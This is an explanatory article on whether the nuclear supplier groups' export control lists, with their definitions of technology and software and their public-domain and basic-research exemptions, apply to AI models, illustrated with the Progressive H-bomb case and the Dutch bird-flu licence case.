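# Do nuclear export controls on technology and software cover AI models?

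## The two nuclear supplier groups and the parts of an AI model

Nuclear export controls are governments' licensing rules for foreign sales of reactors, nuclear fuel, the plants and machines that handle it, and some of the related know-how and software. Much of what governments control comes from lists drawn up by two informal groups of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which both date from the 1970s. An artificial intelligence (AI) developer today may publish a model for anyone in the world to download, sell access to a model over a network, or let the model answer a question from a user in another country. No nuclear supplier did these things in the 1970s. Does a developer that does any of them export something on a nuclear control list?

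Whether nuclear export controls cover an AI model depends on what the two supplier groups agreed to control, how governments turn those agreements into law, and which part of the model has crossed a border. This legal classification is a separate question from danger. A model could worry nuclear experts and still match no entry on either group's list, while the maintenance manual for an ordinary reactor part may need an export licence.

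### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 5 March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and treats every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article III.2, which covers peaceful nuclear trade, a party may not provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the more sensitive kinds of it, unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons.

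The treaty's drafters did not define "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier countries, some not yet parties to the treaty, met in Vienna as a committee chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to settle what the phrase meant. They also wanted common terms of sale, so that no supplier could win business by setting looser conditions. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the committee's papers, which show that the members decided from the outset to keep the group informal and its decisions non-binding. Each member declared that it would apply the shared understandings through its own export law. The committee now has 39 members, all parties to the treaty.

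Its list covers only physical items: nuclear material, reactors, certain non-nuclear materials for reactors, and the plants and equipment of the fuel cycle, from uranium conversion and enrichment to reprocessing. Francisco Tropepi, an Argentine ambassador speaking for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, told the treaty's review conference in May 2026 that Article III.2 leaves out both technology, such as the design information needed to build a reactor, and dual-use goods (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

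A full set of reactor drawings can be exported without falling under Article III.2, so an AI model that may contain traces of such drawings could hardly fall under it. The Zangger Committee's list could cover a model only if somebody could show that the model was equipment or material.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The second group formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which the early controls had failed to prevent. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an introduction from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, India had extracted the plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975. They wanted to control technology as well as hardware and to bring in suppliers outside the treaty, including France. They published their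 first guidelines in 1978 and then did little as a group until 1991.

The group was revived by the discovery that Iraq had built up a secret weapons programme partly by importing industrial goods that were not on any nuclear list. In 1992 the members added a second set of guidelines to cover such goods. They also agreed to supply major nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

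The group has 48 participating governments, according to its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They include all 39 members of the Zangger Committee. The other nine are Brazil, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia. The United States and China, home to the developers of most leading AI models, belong to both groups. Six other governments, including India, Israel and Pakistan, do not take part in the group but have declared that they will follow its guidelines.

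The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat and no budget of its own. Its members meet in plenary once a year and decide everything by consensus. A standing group of technical experts advises on changes to the lists, and members may ask it whether the lists take due account of "new and emerging technologies". The Nuclear Suppliers Group could use this process to add an entry for AI models, but all 48 governments would have to agree to the text. Reitmann reports that rising political tension has already reduced what members are willing to tell one another.

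Agreed changes reach national law at different speeds. The group posts them on its website after each plenary and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years. Each government chooses which of the two publications to act on, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed at the same review conference. The IAEA published the latest consolidated texts on 21 April 2026.

### The Trigger List and the Dual-Use List

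The Trigger List names items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. It is called that because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Each of the two groups keeps its own version, and they coordinate the texts closely. One example of a listed item is the primary coolant pump, which moves the fluid that carries heat away from a reactor's core. The July 2023 version of the list, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), covers pumps especially designed or prepared for that job, such as those with elaborate seals against leaks, but not a pump built for a brewery.

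Only the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a Dual-Use List. Its items have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapons programme or to nuclear activity outside safeguards. One entry in the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers high-density radiation shielding windows, the heavy panes that protect staff while they watch radioactive work. Hospitals and research institutes have good reasons to handle radioactive material, but Reitmann explains that the windows are listed because a weapons laboratory could use them too, and that further criteria limit the entry to the more advanced ones.

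A licensing officer treats Trigger List items and dual-use items differently. Before a Trigger List item is exported, the receiving government must formally assure that it will not use the item for a nuclear explosive, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. For a dual-use item, the officer weighs the risk of diversion, including whether the item suits the stated purpose and whether the buyer has been caught in secret procurement before. The exporter's government should also obtain a statement of end use and an assurance that the item will not be used for a nuclear explosive or in unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work.

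The two lists are also drafted differently, which affects how they apply to products the drafters did not foresee. The IAEA circular describes the Trigger List as illustrative, with notes to help governments interpret it, and the Dual-Use List as definitive, with entries worded narrowly to cover only what is significant and controllable. A government would have little room to bring a new kind of product under the Dual-Use List by interpretation alone. It would have somewhat more room under the Trigger List, though the wording of that list ties its main entries to nuclear plants, their equipment and their materials.

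Both of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists cover software and technology as well as hardware. The group defines technology as specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. The lists have no entry for general nuclear knowledge, so a physics textbook is not controlled just because it explains fission. The group also exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

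### From guidelines to licences

Neither group's rules are legally binding. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group make a political commitment to apply its guidelines, which they carry out through national legislation and licensing. The group does not decide licence applications collectively or check whether its members apply the guidelines correctly. Governments are to scrutinise technology and software as strictly as the listed item itself, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". Two members can therefore accept the same guidelines in good faith and still reach different answers about the same AI model.

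In the United States, an item's classification determines which agency handles its export. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) puts Britain's controlled goods in one national document, with a separate category for nuclear materials, facilities and equipment.

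For Trigger List items, British officials must also ask the receiving government for assurances and, if the item or its listed parts came from abroad, ask the country of origin for consent to re-export. Some assurances arrive within weeks and a few take more than a year, according to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*. This procedure relies on an identifiable buyer in an identifiable country, so it suits a pump better than a file on a public website.

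These controls affect a small share of trade. Reitmann cites European Commission figures showing that in 2022, export controls of every kind covered about 2% of the European Union's exports, and governments refused 0.04%. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive programme. Lawyers call this a catch-all control. Under it, a model that matches no entry on the lists can still need a licence because of who wants it and why.

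### What an AI model consists of

For export classification, an AI model has to be divided into its parts rather than treated as one object. Following how a language model is built helps to identify those parts.

A developer first collects training data, mostly text and computer code. A training program runs this data through a network of calculations and adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. These numbers are the weights. After training, they are stored in a file that nobody can read as text. To produce an answer, another program loads the weights, converts the user's request into numbers, calculates which fragments of text are likely to come next, adds one and repeats. The resulting text, code or other material is the output. It depends on the weights, the running program and the request,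 and all three are needed to produce it.

The kind of release determines which parts of a model leave the developer's hands. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and other people use them over a network. A user in another country sends a request to a server and receives an output, but no copy of the weights. The developer may still place a copy in a foreign data centre, which moves the weights across a border without giving them to any customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. "Open-weight" describes only the weights, and many developers who publish them keep the training data to themselves.

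| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Normally stays with the developer | Often stays with the developer too |
| Weights | Stay under the developer's control | Anyone can download them |
| Code | Normally stays with the developer, apart from tools for sending requests | Code for running the weights is usually public; training code often is not |
| Access over a network | The normal way to use the model | Optional; other companies can also offer it |
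| Outputs | Travel from the developer's server to the user | Can arise on the user's own machine |
| Help from the developer's staff | Comes with some business contracts | Possible, but users can do without it |

Suppose a company that makes primary coolant pumps trains a general-purpose model further on its own unpublished maintenance manuals, then gives a power station abroad access to it. The pump is on the Trigger List, and maintenance counts as use, so the manuals are very probably technology in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's sense. That reasoning doesn't extend to the program that runs the model, which a law firm could also use to search contracts. Training on the manuals has changed the model's weights, but nobody can tell by inspecting the file how much of any page survives in them. Some outputs may reproduce a maintenance procedure step by step, while others may offer advice that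 would suit any pump. If the company also sends an engineer to train the station's crew, that instruction is a transfer of technology whether or not an AI model is involved.

One sale has involved at least five things that might be controlled, and the lists have three categories for them: equipment or material, software, and technology. The category also affects which exemptions apply. Publication can take software or technology outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls, but not equipment such as a pump. Each part of a model therefore needs to be tested separately against each category. If the weights are not software, they might still be technology, and classifying the weights would not settle whether an answer the model gives to a user abroad is controlled.

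## 1971 to 2003: how technology, software and the exemptions were defined

The supplier groups' earliest agreed text covers physical goods, namely uranium, reactors and machines. The groups added technology in 1978 under a narrow definition and adopted a much wider one in 1992. They added software by name to the dual-use guidelines some time between 1996 and 2000. The drafters had blueprints, magnetic tape and visiting engineers in mind, and a licensing officer who has to classify an AI model today still uses their wording.

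### The 1974 memoranda

The Zangger Committee reached its understandings in 1974, and the IAEA published them as two memoranda, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium and plutonium in the forms that the IAEA's statute defines. Memorandum B covers equipment, and non-nuclear materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite when they are for use in a reactor. The committee first revised Memorandum B in 1990, to keep up with nuclear technology, and has revised it several times since.

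The current text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), still lists only material and equipment. None of the seven headings in Memorandum B covers technology or software.

A comparison with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List of July 2023 suggests that the committee left them out on purpose. Both groups warn governments that plants for enriching uranium closely resemble plants that separate isotopes of other elements for medicine and industry. In its note, the Zangger Committee refers to "plants and equipment" and asks governments to review their licensing rules and security practices. In the matching note, the Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "plants, equipment and technology" and also asks governments to review how they classify information. The two groups coordinate their lists closely, so the omission of "technology"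 from the Zangger note is unlikely to be an oversight.

The committee's conditions of sale also presuppose a physical plant. The supplier must specify that nuclear material processed or produced in the facility will not be used for weapons, and must satisfy itself that IAEA safeguards will apply to that material. These conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, today a handful of countries such as India and Pakistan. According to a Zangger Committee paper, countries inside the treaty should still use the list when they decide on re-exports.

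The phrase "especially designed or prepared" is a further obstacle to controlling an AI model under the list. The committee applies it strictly. In November 2025 it deleted an entry for infrared absorption analysers because the ones used in heavy water plants are not especially designed for that work. A general-purpose AI model used by a plant operator would fail the same test, even if it could be shown to be equipment. Each government may still interpret its own commitment and control "relevant items" that the list omits. A government that used this right to control an AI model would be making national policy, and the other 38 members would not have to follow.

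### Technology in 1978

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of its origins, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, India's 1974 test showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The 1978 guidelines therefore covered technology, but defined it narrowly as technical data in physical form that the supplying country had designated as important to the design, construction, operation or maintenance of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants, or of their major critical components. The definition excluded publicly available data, such as those in published books and periodicals, and data that had already been made available internationally without restrictions on further dissemination.

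An unpublished set of drawings for an enrichment plant could meet this test, but drawings for an ordinary power reactor could not, because the test did not cover that kind of plant. A talk in which an engineer explained an enrichment plant from memory would also fail the test, because nothing in physical form changed hands. The designation requirement made the rule easy to administer, because a supplier government could settle a doubtful case by naming the documents it considered important.

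The drafters worried that a country that bought a plant along with its drawings might build a second one without asking anyone, so the 1978 guidelines extended the conditions of sale to later plants that used the transferred technology. This idea survives in the present Trigger List guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer must give assurances about listed items that it later makes "with the help of" transferred equipment or technology. For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology, the buyer also needs the supplier's consent before passing the technology on.

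The guidelines also keep the older focus on the most sensitive plants, as an extra layer of restraint. When a supplier sells an enrichment plant of a proven type, it should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology", and should seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant. It should still share what a regulator needs, and what operators need to install and run the plant safely. The guidelines thus distinguish between documents about the same plant by what a reader could do with them, and a buyer may need one without getting another.

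### The Dual-Use List and the arrival of software

In 1992 the group added its dual-use guidelines as Part 2, and the original guidelines with the Trigger List became Part 1. The title of Part 2 named technology as a subject of the controls from the start. The United Nations library records it as the IAEA's *Guidelines for transfers on nuclear-related dual-use equipment, material and related technology* (1992).

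Part 2 also introduced the definition of technology that the group uses today. It covers the information required for a listed item, whether that is recorded data or assistance from a person, such as an engineer's explanation. The information no longer had to be in physical form, and a supplier government no longer had to designate it. The definition applied to every item on the list, while the earlier one had covered only three kinds of plant.

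For some time, Part 2 defined technology more broadly than Part 1, even though it covered less specialised goods. Know-how for an industrial machine tool could therefore fall under a broader definition than know-how for a reactor. Part 1 later adopted Part 2's wording, and in the July 2023 editions the two definitions differ by one comma.

The title of Part 2 of the guidelines did not mention software in 1992 or in a modification that the IAEA issued in 1996. By March 2000 it had become "Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology". This wording appears in a South African government notice, which put the guidelines into national law by reproducing the whole March 2000 list as a schedule of controlled goods. The title therefore began to name software as a class of controlled item between 1996 and early 2000. Individual entries, such as one for a computer-controlled machine, could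 have mentioned programs earlier.

The title of Part 1, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, does not list what it covers, so it does not show when the same step was taken for the Trigger List. The July 2023 text has a separate section on software controls. In the 2026 IAEA circular, the group describes Part 1 as covering "technology (including software)", which treats software as a kind of technology, but exporters have to follow the definitions, which keep the two separate.

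The group has kept adjusting the software rules. In 2019 it agreed that a licence for a dual-use item also covers the software needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it, according to the chair's letter opening the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). The licence also covers updates that only correct defects, but not source code (the text programmers write) or updates that make the item perform better.

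### Specific information required for a listed item

The present definition of technology has several elements, and information must satisfy all of them. The group does not define "specific" or "required", two of the most important words in the definition.

"Specific" evidently rules out general knowledge, such as a lecture on why dense materials stop radiation. Trade-school handbooks, worked examples and engineering standards fall between such a lecture and a dimensioned drawing, and the text does not define how detailed information must be to count as specific.

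"Required" can be read in two ways. On the wide reading, information is required if a manufacturer could not make the item without it, which would include the instructions for the factory's cranes. On the narrow reading, only information that gives an item its listed characteristics counts, such as how to achieve the density or precision named in the entry. The control clause in both parts supports the narrow reading, because governments agree to scrutinise technology "directly associated" with a listed item, and crane instructions are not. But the wording does not settle which reading is correct, so each government has to choose.

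The information must also serve the development, production or use of an item. Development means all phases before production, and the definition gives eleven examples, including design concepts, design research, prototypes and pilot production schemes. Production runs from construction and production engineering to testing and quality assurance. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. These definitions do not obviously cover buying the item. For example, a list of companies that sell vacuum pumps helps a purchaser, but it does not help anyone develop, make or run a pump.

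The two parts define "use" slightly differently, and the difference could decide a case. Part 1 ends its list of activities with "overhaul or refurbishing", while Part 2 has "overhaul, and refurbishing". A maintenance manual for a Trigger List item plainly meets the Part 1 definition. For a dual-use item, an exporter could argue from the word "and" that information counts as use technology only if it covers all six activities, as the US Department of Commerce has read similar wording in its own regulations. But under Part 2 a licence for an item automatically covers the minimum technology for installing, operating, maintaining and repairing it, and that permission would have little purpose if information on those four activities were already uncontrolled.

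Technology can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. The examples of technical data are blueprints, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, engineering designs and specifications, and manuals and instructions, on paper or on media "such as disk, tape, read-only memories". Technical assistance can include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. Both lists only give examples, so a form of record that did not exist in 1992 can still qualify as technical data.

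Anyone searching the guidelines for AI could misread the word "models" in the first list. It appears between diagrams and formulae, so it means an engineer's scale model or mathematical description of a listed item. An AI model, like a manual or a tape, could count as technical data only if it contained specific information required for a listed item.

### Programs and software

Software means one or more programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions to carry out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Source code qualifies because a standard tool can translate it into machine instructions. Microprograms are short sequences of elementary instructions kept in special storage inside the computer.

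The medium can be a disk, a memory chip or a printed listing. A program stored on a company's server is also fixed in a medium, so this part of the definition excludes very little in practice.

A file of temperature readings contains no "instructions", so it is not a program, even if a program cannot do its job without it. The Dual-Use List suggests that the drafters were aware of this limit. In the 2019 edition, two of the six categories have entries for software "or encryption keys/codes" that release the full performance of certain equipment. Some manufacturers sell a machine with its performance held below the listed level and later send the customer a code that removes the restriction. The code is data, perhaps only a string of characters, and the group chose to name it separately instead of relying on the word "software" to cover it. An exporter could cite those entries as evidence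 that data alone fall outside the definition, which is one reason the classification of model weights is open to dispute. A government could answer that the drafters were only removing doubt.

### In the public domain, and basic scientific research

The exemptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research apply to technology under both parts, and neither exemption excludes sensitive subjects. These controls do not apply to information that qualifies, however useful it might be to a weapons programme, so a government that wants to restrict it needs another legal basis.

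Technology or software is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The group adds that copyright does not count as a restriction, since otherwise almost no modern book would qualify. The test is whether recipients may pass the material on, so a journal that charges for access can meet it if subscribers are free to share what they learn, but a free manual fails if readers must first promise not to share it. On the plain wording, terms that limit how people use the material but let them share it with anyone do not restrict dissemination.

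The phrase "has been made available" refers to something that has already happened, so it clearly covers a drawing that has been on a public website for years. It is much less clear whether it covers the act of posting the drawing, because until then the drawing is unpublished technology, and posting it gives foreign readers access. On one view, publishing the drawing releases it from control at the same moment, so the owner needs no licence. On another, the owner needs a licence to publish it, even though publication ends the control. Courts and agencies have had to deal with this problem since 1979, and open-weight models raise it again.

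The definition also does not specify who must make the information available. If a thief posts a company's drawings online, anyone can read them, but the company has not given up its claim to confidentiality. A government could say that the restrictions still exist, or that they no longer restrict anything. The 1978 version, which referred to data that had been made available internationally, had the same gap.

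Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena and observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The words "principally" and "primarily" allow for mixed motives, so a physicist who hopes that a finding will be useful one day does not lose the exemption. The definition is based on the purpose of the work, so it is the same for university and company laboratories.

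Research covered by this exemption can be hard to distinguish from development. "Design research" is one of the eleven examples in the definition of development, and from the outside it can look much like basic research, with the same instruments, the same equations and often the same people. The difference is whether somebody has a listed item in mind.

### Where Part 1 and Part 2 differ on software

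The two parts now follow the same scheme for technology but not for software, so the same program can be controlled under one part and uncontrolled under the other.

Part 1 has a single software rule for the whole Trigger List, which covers software "especially designed or prepared" for the development, production or use of any item on the list. The rule covers a program that a manufacturer writes to operate a reactor's refuelling machine, but not a spreadsheet that the reactor's engineers use every day, because nobody designed or prepared the spreadsheet for the reactor. For everything else about software transfers, governments are to apply "the same principles" as for technology. The natural reading is that both exemptions, including the one for basic scientific research, also apply to software.

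Part 2 has no general rule controlling software for every listed item. It controls software only where an entry names it, usually with the words "specially designed or modified". If a category has no software entry, a program for the items in that category is not listed software, however specialised it is. Part 2 exempts software in the public domain and, unlike Part 1, also exempts some retail software. The retail exemption applies only if the public can buy the software from stock at retail selling points without restriction, and the supplier designed it so that users can install it without further substantial support. A program that anyone can order would not qualify if the supplier's engineers had to spend a month setting it up. The exemptions for dual-use software do not include basic scientific research.

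The retail exemption dates from a time when software was sold in boxes. Ordinary design programs could help an engineer draw a listed machine part, but no government wanted to require licences to sell them in shops. The wording still refers to stock and selling points, and is written for customers who install a copy. A supplier that keeps the program on its own computers and sells access to it does not fit that description well.

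Under Part 2, a licence to export a dual-use item automatically allows the same customer to receive the minimum technology and software needed to install it and keep it working. Part 1 has no equivalent note, so an exporter of a Trigger List item should expect to account for the manuals and programs as well as the hardware.

### Without a listed item there is no technology

Both definitions of technology refer to items on the list, so information about anything else is not technology in the group's sense, however valuable or secret it is.

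The Trigger List entry for reactors covers every type of fission reactor and expressly excludes fusion reactors. A complete unpublished design for a fusion reactor is therefore not technology under that entry, although parts of it might relate to items elsewhere on the lists. The entry for heat exchangers covers those in a reactor's primary coolant circuit but not those in the emergency cooling system. If one company makes both, only its drawings for the primary circuit exchangers are technology, even though the two sets of drawings might look alike to an outsider.

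The Dual-Use List has six categories, each arranged in the same order: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. In the 2019 edition, which the IAEA published, all six categories have a technology entry, but only three list any software.

| Category of the Dual-Use List, 2019 | Software entries | Technology entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Industrial equipment | Three | Yes |
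| 2. Materials | None | Yes |
| 3. Uranium isotope separation equipment outside the Trigger List | Three | Yes |
| 4. Heavy water plant equipment outside the Trigger List | None | Yes |
| 5. Test and measurement equipment for developing nuclear explosive devices | Two | Yes |
| 6. Components for nuclear explosive devices | None | Yes |

Category 6 controls certain components and the technology for them, but it has no software entry, even though many people would expect it to control software most strictly. No category has an entry for a complete nuclear explosive device.

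The second omission follows from the purpose of the lists. A nuclear weapon has no ordinary use that would put it on the Dual-Use List, and the Trigger List serves civil nuclear trade. Governments did not need a licensing procedure for selling complete weapons, since the treaty already forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer them to anyone. But because the definition of technology depends on the lists, information about a listed component can be technology, while information about a whole device does not qualify merely because it concerns the device, which is not a listed item. National secrecy laws and catch-all controls have to cover that information instead.

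The lists have changed since 2019, but the announced changes concern hardware. At its 2025 plenary the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended one dual-use entry, for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), a notice from the British licensing authority, lists six entries that Britain would amend to match the group's decisions. All six have an A or B in their number, which stands for equipment in the British list. Software entries have a D and technology entries an E. The consolidated Dual-Use List of April 2026 therefore very probably still has no software entry in category 6.

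### A shielding window and its papers

The first item on the Dual-Use List, 1.A.1, is the high-density radiation shielding window. It is a convenient test of these definitions because it is a solid object with three measurements. The entry covers windows that have a "cold area" greater than 0.09 square metres, a density greater than 3 grams per cubic centimetre, and a thickness of 100 millimetres or more. The cold area is the viewing area on the side that receives the least radiation. The entry also covers specially designed frames for such windows.

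The entry does not cover a window of 30 by 30 centimetres, because its area is exactly 0.09 square metres, but a slightly larger window would meet the area condition. Ordinary window glass has a density of about 2.5, so it would not qualify at any thickness. A window with a viewing area of 50 by 50 centimetres, a density of 4 and a thickness of 150 millimetres meets all three conditions and is a listed item. If the same window were only 80 millimetres thick, the entry would not cover it, and the papers about it would not be technology for a listed window.

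The company's unpublished production drawing for the thicker window is controlled technology. A drawing is technical data, and manufacture is a phase of production. Because the drawing gives the window's dimensions and tolerances, it is specific information directly associated with production. The factory needs it to make the window, so it counts as "required" even on a fairly narrow reading. The company has not published it, and nobody drew it to learn about fundamental principles. An official should scrutinise its export as closely as the export of the window.

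A licence for the window automatically covers what the customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it, so the company may send the fitting instructions too. The company needs a separate licence to send the production drawing, because the customer could use it to make more windows.

The drawing also stays controlled if the company files it among a hundred thousand unrelated pages and sends the whole archive abroad. Under a note in Part 2, which applies to hardware, a large machine that contains a listed component is controlled only if the component is the machine's principal element, judged by factors such as quantity and value, and somebody could feasibly remove it or put it to other uses. The technology controls have no such note, so on the present wording one controlled page in the archive is enough to require a licence.

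By contrast, a textbook page that explains how to calculate the thickness of radiation shielding for a given source is in the public domain. The publisher sells the book to anyone who wants it, and the only restriction on passing on the contents is copyright, which does not count. The method is probably also too general to be specific information, since it applies to concrete walls and lead bricks as well as to windows.

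The exemption applies to information, whichever document contains it. If the window company allows the publisher to print its production drawing in the next edition, the information in that drawing is in the public domain, and the copy in the company's safe is no longer controlled. Any handwritten notes on that copy that the book leaves out are still unpublished technology.

The last document is a physics paper that reports how gamma rays lose energy in several kinds of heavy glass. The physicists wanted to test a theory and had no product in mind. While the paper is still a manuscript, it is not in the public domain, but it is the result of basic scientific research, so they can send it to a colleague abroad without a licence under these controls. As with the textbook, an official might not even need to consider the exemption, because a general result about glass is hardly required for making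 one company's window.

Now suppose the window company pays the same laboratory to compare three kinds of glass and recommend one for its 150-millimetre window. The physicists use the same instruments and write a similar manuscript, but this work has a specific practical aim. Choosing a material for a planned product is design research, which belongs to development. The unpublished report is therefore technology if it is specific enough and the company really needs it to design the window. An official who compared the two manuscripts might see little difference and would have to ask why the physicists did each piece of work. If the company later lets the laboratory publish the second report in an open journal, the report enters the public domain and its original purpose no longer affects its classification.

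## 1979 to 2015: court cases and nuclear computer codes that tested the exemptions

No court interprets the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, so the best evidence of how far the "public" and "basic" exemptions reach comes from disputes under national and European law. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. In 2012 the Dutch government made a virologist apply for an export licence before a journal could publish his paper on bird flu. US officials also decide which foreigners may run certain nuclear computer programs, while anyone can download, for free, a program that does similar calculations.

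### The Progressive case

Early in 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had assembled it from public sources, and he wanted ordinary citizens to be able to form their own opinions about nuclear weapons. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials answered that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

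Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication with a temporary order on 9 March, which he replaced with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he wrote that he knew of no earlier case in U.S. history in which a court had blocked a publication in this way.

The government relied on the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which define "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified. Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), a newspaper column written during the case, that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified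 or leaked the information. Anything that met the definition was secret from the start, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines technology in relation to a listed item, but the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers a whole subject and does not exempt public information or basic research. Morland's use of public sources therefore mattered only indirectly. The Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The defendants argued that publishing facts any diligent reader could find would do neither. Warren rejected the argument because the article contained concepts that he could not find in any public source.

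In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction. By then the defendants could cite two government reports that had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of them contained the concepts in dispute. Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. He also dismissed several newspaper and magazine articles as too speculative and general to count.

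That result would be harder to reach under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's public-domain test, because a library that puts a report on an open shelf makes it available to every visitor. A government could still argue that secrecy law restricted the report all along and that a clerk's error could not remove the restriction.

On 16 September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter containing much of the same material as the *Progressive* article. The letter was by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day because an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

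No appeal court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it remains one trial judge's preliminary view of a secrecy statute. It is even weaker as authority on nuclear export lists. Much of the article would probably not count as technology under the group's present definitions, because a complete nuclear explosive device is not a listed item.

### A licence for a bird-flu paper

The Dutch case concerned research on bird flu, but it depended on nearly the same wording as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemptions. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He offered the results to *Science*, an American journal. The following April the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence. The maximum penalty for going ahead without one was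 six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later, and the paper appeared in June. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time that a European government had required such a licence for a scientific manuscript.

The government relied on the European Union's 2009 dual-use regulation. One of its annexes lists sensitive goods of every kind, from reactor parts to viruses, along with the technology for them. Charatsis explains in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the exemptions for public-domain information and basic scientific research came from the international supplier groups. These exemptions also apply to the annex's nuclear entries, so a court that interprets them in a case about a virus is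 interpreting the same words that a European licensing officer would apply to a reactor drawing.

The Erasmus Medical Centre challenged the licence requirement before the district court in Haarlem. Both sides accepted that the annex listed the virus and the technology for it, so they disputed only the exemptions. Fouchier's side argued that other scientists had already published the methods, some as early as 2000, and had identified the relevant mutations in earlier pandemics. It said the team had used this public knowledge systematically to learn how such a virus could spread between mammals, so the paper was both in the public domain and basic research.

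On 20 September 2013 the court ruled for the government on both points. The judges held that officials should read the regulation's exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists mainly to stop the spread of weapons. They accepted that the methods were known, but found that the team had taken steps and made choices that led to entirely new results. They saw *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as further evidence that the results were new.

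If acceptance by a journal shows that a paper is not yet public, the public-domain exemption can hardly ever protect a research paper before it appears, because good journals rarely publish what everyone already knows. The author has to rely on the exemption for basic research instead.

The court read that exemption narrowly too. It described making the virus transmissible through the air as a practical goal, which took the work outside basic research. The government had argued that even if the project as a whole had a fundamental purpose, the individual experiments had practical ones. But most experiments look practical at that level of detail, since even a physicist testing a theory has to solve practical problems to build a detector. The definition refers to work undertaken "principally" to learn fundamental principles, and that word fits an assessment of the whole project better than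 one of each step. However, Fouchier had weakened his own case by sometimes describing the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

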